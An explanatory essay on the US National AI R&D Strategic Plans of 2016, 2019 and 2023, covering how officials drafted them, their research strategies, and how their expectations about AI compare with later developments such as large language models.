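# The US National AI R&amp;D Strategic Plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

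## What are the plans, who wrote them and what could they direct?

In the three US National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plans, the White House science office and its interagency committees set priorities for federally funded AI research. The National Science and Technology Council published the first, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), in October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration. It issued a revised edition, also titled *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), in June 2019 under President Trump, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) in May 2023 under President Biden.

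To decide what public money should fund, the drafters had to judge what AI could already do, how far off its harder goals were and which problems companies would leave alone. They did not set out to predict AI's future, but they wrote these judgements down, so later readers can check them.

Several US agencies fund AI research, each with its own mission and budget. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the work in universities, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds military projects, and the National Institutes of Health funds medical ones. Such agencies draft a federal R&D strategic plan together so that their separate programmes fit into one portfolio. By 2016 the government already had such plans for big data, cybersecurity, privacy and nanotechnology.

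### The institutions

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science. OSTP also helps the White House budget office review agencies' research spending each year. OSTP's director manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body through which agencies coordinate research. The council does most of its work in committees and subcommittees of agency officials.

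One of those subcommittees runs the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates computing research across agencies and dates back to the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. The programme is supported by a standing staff, the National Coordination Office. Roughly, OSTP gave the AI plans their political direction, the NSTC provided the forum and the name on the cover, and NITRD provided specialists and staff. In 2016 several NITRD groups did work that touched on AI, but none was responsible for coordinating AI research, which is partly why the first plan needed a special task force.

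### How officials made each edition

The first plan took about four months. On 3 May 2016 the White House announced a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. On 15 June the subcommittee directed NITRD to write a strategic plan, and NITRD formed a task force co-chaired by Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny. Parker ran the NSF division for information and intelligent systems, and Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other ten members came from agencies including NASA, the National Security Agency, DARPA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The subcommittee wanted a clear set of priorities, a focus on areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and attention to the supply of AI researchers.

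The task force drew on agency contributions, a budget-office survey of federal computing research, public meetings, published work and replies to an OSTP request for information, which is a formal call for public comment. The request asked how the country could best prepare for a future with AI, so the public commented on AI policy in general. Respondents to the two later requests had an existing plan to criticise. The leaders of the NITRD subcommittee signed the covering letter on 13 October 2016.

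The revision began in August 2018, when the Trump administration directed the Select Committee on AI to refresh the plan. The White House had chartered this committee of senior research officials under the NSTC earlier that year. In September, NITRD's coordination office asked the public whether the seven strategies of 2016 needed revising or replacing. Nearly 50 researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and others replied, and agencies did their own reviews. Nobody called for removing any strategy. Many respondents wanted the government to work more closely with companies, and the committee added an eighth strategy on partnerships.

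President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on 11 February 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative and directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology official who signed the 2019 update's covering letter on 21 June, linked the update to the order, though the revision had begun six months before the order.

By then the NSTC had also divided its AI work into three levels. The Select Committee handled strategy, the machine learning subcommittee had the job of writing and maintaining the plan, and a working group of research managers and technical experts under NITRD coordinated the agencies' programmes.

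OSTP asked for comments on the next revision in February 2022 and received more than 60 responses. Most touched on AI's ethical and social implications or on its safety and security. The Select Committee is the named author of the 2023 update, but a 27-person team drafted it, including ten people from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Four people worked on both this edition and the first: Faisal D'Souza, David Kuehn, Nikunj Oza and Craig Schlenoff. The White House released the update on 23 May 2023 as one of three AI announcements that day, as AIhub reported in *Latest AI announcements from the US Government include updated strategic plan* (2023).

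The dates matter for anyone using the 2023 plan as evidence of foresight. OSTP asked for comments about ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the team was still writing the plan after the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which it mentions by name.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, urged the second Trump administration to refocus the plan on its pledge to make AI work for Americans. ITIF wrote in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". The plan's emphasis has reflected those priorities, but its structure has done so much less. Officials under three presidents kept the same seven headings with modest rewording, and the 2023 team judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid.

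### The seven strategies

The 2016 plan has seven numbered priorities. In plain words, they are:

1. Pay for long-term AI research, including risky work that may take ten years or more to bear fruit.
2. Learn how to build AI systems that work well alongside people.
3. Study the ethical, legal and social effects of AI, and find ways to design systems that respect ethical and legal norms.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure before they come into wide use.
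5. Build public datasets and test environments that any researcher can share.
6. Develop technical standards and benchmarks, meaning common tests, for measuring AI systems.
7. Find out what AI research workforce the country has and what it will need.

The task force pictured Strategies 3 to 7 as foundations for the research under Strategies 1 and 2, with practical applications on top. The strategies are not numbered in order of priority. The 2019 plan added an eighth strategy, and the 2023 plan added a ninth, on international collaboration.

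### Basic terms

The task force described machine learning as the part of AI that lets computers learn from experience or examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks are made of simple, connected calculating units, and the connections strengthen or weaken during training.

The plans also divide AI by breadth. Narrow AI performs one specialised task. The 2016 plan's example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. AlphaGo would have needed heavy re-engineering to do anything else. General AI would have the flexibility of human intelligence across many kinds of thinking, including language, perception, reasoning and planning.

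A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People can use it for many tasks, from translation to programming. Such models appeared after the 2016 plan. The 2023 plan treats them as a kind of foundation model, its term for a system that learns from masses of unlabelled data and that developers can adapt to many fields. They don't fit the older vocabulary well. A system that drafts contracts and also writes software is hardly narrow in the 2016 sense, but doing both does not mean it has the full range of human abilities.

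### What the plans could not do

None of the editions could allocate funding, because Congress sets agency budgets. The 2016 task force also stated that it was not defining research agendas for individual agencies. Each agency would continue to choose projects that suited its own mission, legal powers and budget, as long as the overall portfolio stayed consistent with the plan. The seven strategies were still far from a research programme. The task force recommended that the government follow up with an implementation framework, and it called for detailed roadmaps.

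Any force the plans' priorities had came largely through other documents. Executive Order 13859 directed the heads of research agencies to consider AI when preparing budget proposals, but only "as appropriate" to their missions. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget also send agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities. The 2023 plan cites the memorandum for fiscal year 2024, which included trustworthy AI. Because agencies could follow such guidance closely or loosely, it is hard to credit the plans with any particular grant or blame them for a gap.

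The plans did not regulate anyone either. The 2016 task force set no policy on the use of AI and left AI's effects on jobs to the Council of Economic Advisers. The 2019 update states that it is "solely concerned" with research and development priorities. The 2023 team left regulation to other federal documents, such as the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary. The plans call for research on AI systems that can explain their decisions, for example, but they do not require companies' systems to do so.

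### From White House habit to legal duty

The first two editions were written because the White House wanted them, but the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 made the plan a legal requirement. As codified, the Act required an interagency committee to develop a strategic plan for AI within two years of 1 January 2021 and requires it to update the plan at least every three years. The White House gave that role to the Select Committee, which it expanded and made permanent in January 2021.

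Congress also specified the contents. The plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for how agencies will:

- identify the research that needs federal leadership and investment;
- support long-term funding for work that crosses disciplines;
- support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias questions;
- provide datasets and computing facilities;
- coordinate education and training, and a network of AI research institutes.

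The same committee must propose a coordinated AI budget every year, but the statute lists that as a separate duty. Even the legally required plan appropriates no money.

The first deadline was 1 January 2023, so the May 2023 update came nearly five months late. The update ends with a list of metrics that cites the Act. The metrics include the level of investment in AI research, the number of scholarships and fellowships, the number of programmes that several agencies share, and the number of datasets and users of a proposed national computing resource. All of these measure money, activity or use, so an agency could score well on every one without making an AI system safer or more capable.

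Counting from May 2023, the next revision was due by May 2026. Work on it began on 29 April 2025, when NITRD's coordination office asked in the Federal Register (2025) how "the previous administration's" plan "can be rewritten". Comments closed a month later, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* describes a coming plan for the next three to five years. In August 2026 the journalist Alina Maria Stan wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", by which she may have meant this one. The duty to revise the plan ends when the whole initiative expires, which another section of the U.S. Code sets at ten years after 1 January 2021.

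### Old text and new text

A sentence in the 2019 or 2023 edition may express a judgement from an earlier year. In 2019 the Select Committee put new material in a shaded box at the top of each of the seven original strategies and reprinted the 2016 wording underneath, so readers can tell the two apart. The introduction and Strategy 8 were new, and a general section on research strategy came from the 2016 plan with what the committee called minor edits.

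One of those edits has some substance. In 2016 the priorities covered areas "that industry is unlikely to address", and in 2019 the committee added "on their own", which fits that edition's new strategy on partnerships. The committee said the text below the boxes stood as it originally appeared, but it changed slightly too, with a "recent" National Research Council report becoming a "2012" one.

The committee thought the old text still offered useful context, but it warned that "some of the original details may have become out of date". A 2016 claim about the limits of AI that reappears in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that officials still believed it, because their decision to keep the strategy does not show that they had checked every sentence under it.

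The 2023 plan drops the boxes that set off new text in the 2019 edition. A note at the front says that the document combines relevant text from both earlier plans with new updates, but the strategies don't label which wording is old and which is new. For example, the 2023 plan repeats the 2016 sentence "Perception is an intelligent system's window into the world" without marking it as earlier text. The passage on robots places significant advances in "the last decade" in both the 2016 and 2023 plans, though those two decades overlap by only about three years.

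Elsewhere the team rewrote inherited passages without marking the changes. The 2016 task force had asked for theory to explain why machine learning often works well in practice. In the 2023 version, the team asked how some techniques work, "especially generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Passages that mention generative AI or foundation models are recognizably recent, but readers can date most other sentences in the 2023 update only by looking for the same words in the earlier editions.

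## What did the plans expect AI to become, and what happened?

Almost none of the statements in the plans have dates or probabilities attached, so readers can't score them as they would weather forecasts. Readers can still check the statements, but different kinds need different tests.

- A stated expectation can turn out right or wrong. It earns more credit if it could easily have failed.
- A description of current limits can be accurate for its year and then go out of date. That isn't a mistake unless the drafters implied that the limit would last.
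- A call for research shows what the drafters thought was hard. It often also shows how they expected researchers to solve the problem, which can be more revealing.
- A silence counts against an edition only if the missing development was already visible and fell within the drafters' subject.

Reprinted wording counts for the year in which someone first wrote it.

### The five assumptions

In the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 plan, the task force listed five assumptions about the future:

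1. AI would grow more sophisticated and more widespread.
2. Its effects on society would increase, including on jobs, education, public safety, national security and economic growth.
3. Industry would invest more in it.
4. Industry would still neglect some important research, because the benefits of that research would be public goods, which companies tend to underfund.
5. Demand for AI experts would keep growing and put pressure on employers.

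Whether the assumption about neglected research held depends on what companies and agencies later funded. The other four held, but they show little foresight because they gave the direction of change without its size. The task force's wording would have fit a ten per cent rise in industry investment as well as it fit the boom that followed.

### Three waves and six milestones

The task force told the history of AI as a series of waves. In the first, which peaked with the expert systems of the 1980s, engineers wrote human experts' knowledge down as if-then rules. These systems solved some narrow problems but could not learn or deal with uncertainty. The second wave began in the 2000s, when more data, cheap parallel computing and better techniques made machine learning work. A possible third wave of "explanatory and general AI" was just beginning.

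The 2016 plan comes closest to a theory of how general AI might come about in its account of the third wave. Systems would build explanatory models of the world, which would let people see the basis for an output and correct it. The models would also speed up learning and perhaps supply "meaning" or "understanding", from which more general abilities could follow.

Much of the hoped-for behaviour did arrive. Language models hold natural conversations and take on tasks that are new to them. The task force had seen explanation as a route to generality, but developers reached a good deal of generality by giving second-wave neural networks far more data and computing power. The resulting models did not come with explanations, and the National Science and Technology Council's 2023 update still listed explaining and auditing deep learning models among "difficult technical problems".

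The task force also listed the years in which AI first beat human performance: chess (1997), trivia (2011), Atari games (2013), image recognition (2015), speech recognition (2015) and Go (2016). It thought such milestones were coming faster, and more followed. But each was a result on a particular test. Although the task force listed speech recognition, it wrote in the same plan's language section that current systems could not deal with noisy surroundings, heavy accents or children's speech, all of which most people can manage.

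### Learning from a few examples

One limit the task force described in 2016 was that image recognition systems needed people to label thousands of examples, while most humans can learn from only a few. Medical students, for example, learn a procedure by watching a doctor. A Go master might play a few thousand games in training, but a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo did. The task force called for "new approaches" that would bring machines closer to human learning.

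Garris, a member of the task force, used the contrast to define narrow and general AI in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides he presented after the plan came out. Under narrow AI, which he headed "Today's AI", he listed "learns from thousands of labeled examples". Under general AI, which he headed "Future AI?", he listed learning from few examples or from unstructured data, and applying knowledge to new tasks.

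The future capabilities in that column began to appear within four years. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody had to label this text, because the model learned to predict the next token, and the text already contained the correct answer.

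The researchers then tested the model on dozens of tasks without training it further. In the "few-shot" condition, they gave it a prompt with solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved case to complete. They also tested it with one example and with none. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot condition.

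The comparison most relevant to the 2016 claim comes from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8. BERT-Large, a Google language model further trained on about 125,000 labelled examples from the same tests, scored 69.0. The best specially trained system scored much higher, at 89.0. On one test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

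Image recognition, the task force's own example, soon followed. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford, Jong Wook Kim, Chris Hallacy and colleagues reported training a model on 400 million images and accompanying text from the internet. It matched ResNet-50 on the standard ImageNet test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is a smaller relative of the network behind the plan's 2015 image milestone.

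Machines only partly closed the gap with human learning. GPT-3 needed few examples of each new task because it had already processed an enormous amount of text. A person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need roughly 1,700 years to read the 300 billion tokens used to train it, which is longer than AlphaGo's hundreds of years of Go. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the model was trained on far more text than any person sees in a lifetime. They also could not tell whether it was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks from its training.

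The distinction mattered less to users, because developers later trained models to follow instructions, and most people now give them no examples. The task force correctly described the limit of AI in 2016 but looked for the remedy in more human-like learning. Developers instead succeeded by using an existing method at much greater scale, on data that nobody had to label.

### Language as an interface

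The plans' expectations about language differ most from what later happened. The 2016 plan discusses language in its own passage under Strategy 2, on human-AI collaboration, alongside data visualisation and user interfaces. It treats language mainly as a way for people to communicate with a machine whose abilities came from something other than language.

The plan listed what language systems still lacked: the ability to hold a dialogue in real time, infer what the other person wants, choose a suitable style, recover from misunderstandings and generalise more easily across languages. Language models now do all of these to a useful degree. Speech recognition improved in a similar way. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Tao Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and that it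 coped much better with unfamiliar recordings than earlier systems had.

The task force also wanted research on "acquiring useful structured domain knowledge" in a form that language systems could read. It was guessing that someone would have to organise the facts first. Large language models instead learned a great deal from ordinary, unorganised text, enough to discuss medicine or law. They learned it unreliably, and developers often connect them to databases and search engines, so structured knowledge is still useful.

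The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 update reprints the language passage unchanged, despite new evidence. Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and the language model BERT in October 2018. In February 2019, four months before the update, OpenAI announced GPT-2. Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that this one model could attempt translation, summarising and question answering without task-specific training.

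The 2019 update does not mention transformers, BERT or GPT-2. The committee's new text for Strategy 1 lists natural language processing among the areas that need work "beyond ML" (machine learning), although machine learning was about to take over the whole field. Another new passage gives an example of federal language research at the National Institutes of Health, which again took the structured-knowledge approach and drew on a database of 96.3 million facts extracted from medical papers.

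The committee did cite one document that pointed towards what was coming, *AI and Compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. The committee cited it once to support investment in software, hardware and security, and once on the growing need for computing capacity. The committee drew no conclusion about what systems trained with so much more computing power might be able to do.

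The omission of GPT-2 is open to criticism, because the committee could have known about it and had the stated purpose of taking account of new research. But GPT-2 was not an obvious turning point. By its developers' own measure, its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article being summarised. A committee could reasonably have decided not to reorganise a national plan around it. Leaving out transformers altogether, two years after their introduction, is harder to excuse.

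### What the 2023 team wrote about language models

The 2023 update, published six months after ChatGPT's release, introduced foundation models as "a development toward scalable general-purpose AI" and named BERT and GPT-4 as familiar examples. It said that such systems had skills that "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". It also noted that they "hallucinate", meaning that they state falsehoods as fact, and that they repeat biases from the internet text used to train them. The update called for research to make them more reliable, more resistant to attack, easier to interpret and safer with private data, and for theory to explain the "emerging properties" of generative AI.

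Strategy 2 no longer has a section on language processing. The passage on general-purpose AI no longer includes the statement that most researchers thought such AI was decades away, and it has no new estimate in its place.

The 2023 plan listed the right problems, and developers were still working on several of them in late 2026. But almost all of them were already known by May 2023 to people who used ChatGPT or read about GPT-4, so listing them was not a prediction. The plan's one prediction here, that data-intensive AI would "dramatically" increase computing demand, along with its environmental effects, was correct.

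The 2023 plan also kept the earlier expectation about structured knowledge. A few paragraphs before its passage on foundation models, it called the lack of a standard infrastructure for encoding knowledge a fundamental challenge and suggested an "Open Knowledge Network". It did not discuss how far models like GPT-4 had reduced the need for one.

### Hardware and the cost of entry

The 2016 task force understood that progress in deep learning depended on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. It expected hardware designed for AI to perform better than GPUs. Its only example was the neuromorphic processor, a chip loosely modelled on the organisation of the brain. The task force thought it "reasonable to assume" that such chips would become widely available through cloud services.

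The 2016 plan correctly expected companies to rent out specialised AI chips over the internet, but the neuromorphic chips it gave as an example are still little used. Companies mostly rent out GPUs and other accelerators built to multiply large arrays of numbers quickly. Google had announced one of these, its Tensor Processing Unit, five months before the plan appeared. The 2023 plan added accelerators to its account of recent progress but kept the neuromorphic example.

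The task force also thought that barriers to entry were "extremely low" for narrow AI, because free software and rented computing would let entrepreneurs build products without expensive equipment or much expertise. This has come true for people who build on someone else's model, and more fully than the task force could have expected, since they can now describe what they want in ordinary language. But the barriers to training a leading model rose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The task force's claim was not wrong, since it covered only narrow AI, but the task force did not foresee an industry in which thousands of cheap products depend on a few very expensive models. That problem later led to plans for shared public computing.

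### Did they foresee the uses?

The 2016 plan listed possible applications that now look familiar. Automated tutors would adapt to each student. Software would summarise search results, translate speech as people talked, arrange meetings, find evidence in legal documents and perhaps "formulate legal arguments". AI would help scientists read publications, generate testable hypotheses, run experiments and engineer new software.

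People now use large language models for every item in that paragraph, though not always safely. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The task force expected legal arguments of "increasing sophistication" but did not warn that a system might produce a fluent argument with invented precedents.

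The task force seems to have foreseen the uses but not that one kind of model would serve most of them. The footnotes largely support this, because they cite work from separate research communities that were building separate systems. For summarising, the task force cited a 2000 article on automatic summaries; for spoken translation, a 2008 paper on phones for travellers; for scheduling, a 2006 paper on a time-management program; for law, a history of 25 years of specialist conferences; and for scientific hypotheses, a 2009 paper called *The Automation of Science*.

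But the same footnotes show that researchers had been working on all these uses for years, so listing them took a good survey of the field more than foresight. The list also leaves out some uses, such as generating images or video. And many of the uses it does include, such as factory scheduling, fraud detection and monitoring bridges for damage, don't depend mainly on language models even now.

The task force did see the choice between one system and many. In its discussion of human-AI collaboration, it complained that most existing methods were "point solutions" and that building a new one for every application "does not scale". It wanted researchers to compare general systems with large collections of specialised ones, which might work better on each problem. It left open which approach was better, and nothing in the plan suggests that a program trained to predict text might be the answer.

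### "Still decades away"

In its boldest statement about timing, the 2016 plan reported that most researchers believed general AI was "still decades away", though there was "no general consensus". The council's Committee on Technology went further in the companion policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It agreed with private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive for at least decades, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The report also cited a survey in which half the researchers had put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. That was only 24 years away, so "at least decades" was a fairly confident reading of the evidence. The committee hedged by recommending that the government monitor progress, which Garris summarised as watching for milestones that "foreshadow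 leaps in AI capability".

The plan's statement was accurate as a report of opinion. Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than the plan's definition of general AI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061, but also a 10% chance within nine years, which the phrase "decades away" leaves out.

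Grace, Harlan Stewart, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' 10% date was 2027 and their 50% date was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date given by researchers who answered the same question the year before. Even after ChatGPT, the 50% date was still more than two decades away. But a planner who took the 2016 sentence as settled would have missed how quickly the estimate could change.

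Ten years after the first plan, the evidence on the plans' expectations is mixed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The three plans' accounts of narrow AI would not lead a reader to expect a conversational system that can contribute to such a result.

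Mathematics, however, suits AI unusually well. A computer can check whether a formal proof is right, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and users can discard the failures. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

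That chasm matters because the 2016 definition of general AI requires human flexibility across many kinds of thinking. A system can prove theorems better than nearly everyone and still not meet it. The forecast of "decades" is not yet false, since even two decades would end in 2036. But the accompanying statement that current systems were "still far from achieving this goal" became much less convincing within four years, when GPT-3 began to do many unrelated tasks from a few lines of instruction. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, it will more likely be because general AI arrived earlier than predicted than because it arrived later.

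## How did the research priorities change, and what came of them?

Officials kept the seven original headings and added two, so most of the change happened underneath the headings. Outside the safety strategy, the main shifts were:

| Strategy | New emphasis in 2019 | New emphasis in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Areas of AI beyond machine learning | "Fundamental and responsible" research; risks of generative AI |
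| 2. Human-AI collaboration | The future of work | Measuring how well human-AI teams perform; preventing misuse |
| 3. Ethics, law and society | Civil liberties, privacy and "American values" | Equity; accountability that others can verify |
| 5. Shared data and test environments | Wider access to datasets | A more diverse community of users |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Technical standards and related tools | Links to the *AI Bill of Rights* blueprint and NIST's risk framework |
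| 7. Workforce | People who work alongside AI, as well as those who build it | Skills for using AI effectively |
| 8. Partnerships with companies | New | "Responsible" research |
| 9. International collaboration | Part of Strategy 8 | New |

### Why officials made the changes

The 2019 committee also cut the 2016 plan's vision of a society that uses AI safely for everyone's benefit, its survey of the state of AI, and its two recommendations. The first called for a framework to coordinate agencies' research, and the National Science and Technology Council said that its new three-level committee structure carried this out. The second called for a study of the AI research workforce. The committee did not explain why it dropped that one, and Strategy 7 still called for a better understanding of workforce needs in both 2019 and 2023. The committee also gave no reason for cutting the survey, though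 an updated one would have been the obvious place to discuss transformers.

Strategy 8 is the strategy that came most clearly from public comments. In 2018, commenters called for closer work with companies, reflecting the rapid growth of private AI research. The idea also suited the administration, which had brought executives and the heads of industrial laboratories to a White House AI summit that May.

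Under Strategy 3, the committee listed an NSF programme on fairness in AI that Amazon was helping to fund. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected in *Nature* in May 2019 that NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of public research for a tiny fraction of the company's research budget. He thought this weakened public research as a counterweight to industry. NSF's rules gave Amazon no role in choosing the winning projects, which resolved part of the objection but not the worry that a company can influence a field by deciding which topics to support.

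The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of more than 3,000 AI researchers, commented on each of the 2016 strategies in a response published in NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018). It argued that neither existing grant programmes nor industry projects were likely to explain intelligent behaviour, and that doing so would take "significant investments in shared resources and infrastructure". The committee used that phrase in its new text for Strategy 1 and cited the AAAI in a footnote.

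Some of the AAAI's other ideas had no chance of being adopted because the committee had ruled out recommending regulation. For example, the AAAI wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

The most noticeable addition in 2023 was the word "responsible", which officials put into the title of Strategy 1 and the summary of Strategy 8. Both the 2022 comments and the Biden administration's AI policy had emphasized ethics and safety, so it's hard to say which influenced the change more.

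Strategy 9 looks more like the administration's own idea. The National Science and Technology Council mentioned no demand for an international strategy in its summary of the 2022 comments. The 2019 plan included cooperation with allies in Strategy 8, alongside protecting American research from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The 2023 plan made international cooperation a separate strategy and tied it to shared problems such as health care and environmental sustainability.

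The team also revised the research agenda under Strategy 1. It dropped the section on human-like AI and merged the sections on general-purpose and scalable systems. It added federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by exchanging model updates but not their data. It also added "digital twins", which are virtual copies of physical objects or processes, and computing that uses less energy.

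### Did industry leave the gaps that the drafters expected?

All three editions are based on the idea that federal money should go where companies will not invest. In his 2019 covering letter, Kratsios wrote that federal investments should not be "unnecessarily duplicative of industry investments". To apply that rule, officials have to guess where companies will invest.

The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The latest official figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Its tables add up to about $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. These totals include the AI-related share of other computing programmes, and agencies have changed how they count AI since 2015, so the growth is only approximate. Inflation explains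 a small part of the increase.

The National Institutes of Health accounted for about $1.27 billion, nearly a third of the 2024 total. Most of that was in programmes with a main purpose other than AI, such as managing biomedical data.

For 2026 the president requested just over $2.8 billion, a third less than the 2025 estimate. NSF's share would have fallen from about $890 million to $517 million. The council described AI as a priority, but AI made up about 36% of federal computing research in both the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request, so the proposed cuts would have reduced AI funding by about the same proportion as the rest. The council attributed the lower request to agencies looking for savings, and said that agencies tend to end up spending more in high-priority fields than was requested. Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to NSF's overall budget in January 2026.

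Companies spend far more on AI than federal agencies do. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that large technology companies worldwide spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, mostly on research, development and deployment. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, more than all US agencies together had for AI research that year.

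In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, urged the government to close more of the gap by raising non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. The president's request for that year was less than a tenth of that sum, even including defence research.

The drafters guessed wrong about several topics. Companies put enormous sums into general-purpose AI, perception and specialised chips, all of which the 2016 task force had listed under Strategy 1. The AAAI made a similar mistake in 2018, when it called common sense knowledge a major unsolved problem and doubted that industry projects would resolve such challenges. Companies' language models soon supplied much of that knowledge, though unreliably.

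Companies even took up part of the ethics strategy. In 2016 the task force called for training data that reflected "an appropriate value system", with examples of preferred behaviour in difficult moral cases. It also described a design in which a separate monitor checks the main AI system. Developers now routinely train language models on examples and ratings of good answers, and many use a second model to screen the outputs. They had a commercial reason to do so, because few customers want a chatbot that insults them or helps with crimes.

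The premise worked better for things that many people can use without paying. Protein structure is a good test because a company did produce a public good. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with remarkable accuracy, and the company later released more than 200 million predictions for free. But it trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that US agencies had helped fund for decades, and demonstrated the system's accuracy in a blind competition supported by the National Institutes of Health. Strategies 5 and 6 were meant to support shared data and benchmarks like these.

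Vendors also have little reason to pay for independent public comparisons that might embarrass them. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. But NIST had been testing face recognition since long before the first plan, so the plans didn't start this work.

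### From shared computing to a national resource

By 2019, university researchers had trouble getting enough computing power for large AI experiments. The AAAI had warned that companies were drawing academics away with higher pay and with computing facilities that universities lacked. The committee's call for shared infrastructure was an early official response.

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University campaigned for a national research cloud in 2020. That year Congress ordered a task force to design a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students access to computing, data and software. In its January 2023 report, the task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF began a much smaller pilot a year later with other agencies and private partners.

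The plan may have helped make the case to Congress, but the Stanford campaign is at least as plausible a cause. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed NSF to launch the pilot, had a more direct effect.

By August 2026 the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Thirteen agencies and 28 private contributors had supplied resources. These figures measure access, but not how much computing each team received or what it discovered.

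The reliance on private contributors bears out a concern that two research organisations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, raised in 2021. They argued that a national resource built on commercial cloud services could strengthen the companies whose dominance it was supposed to offset. The task force responded by proposing a mix of public and commercial providers. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed getting more computing, models and data from leading technology companies and setting up a "lean and sustainable" operation to run the resource.

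### From long-term research to the AI institutes

In its *2016–2019 Progress Report*, published in November 2019, the interagency working group on AI sorted agencies' projects under the strategies they served. The report is a useful inventory, but it is weak evidence that the plan influenced those projects. DARPA's Explainable AI programme fits the plan closely, but the agency asked for proposals in August 2016, two months before the plan came out. The 2019 update is weak evidence for the same reason, since its list of programmes that agencies had "initiated" since 2016 opens with foundational research that NSF "has continued to fund".

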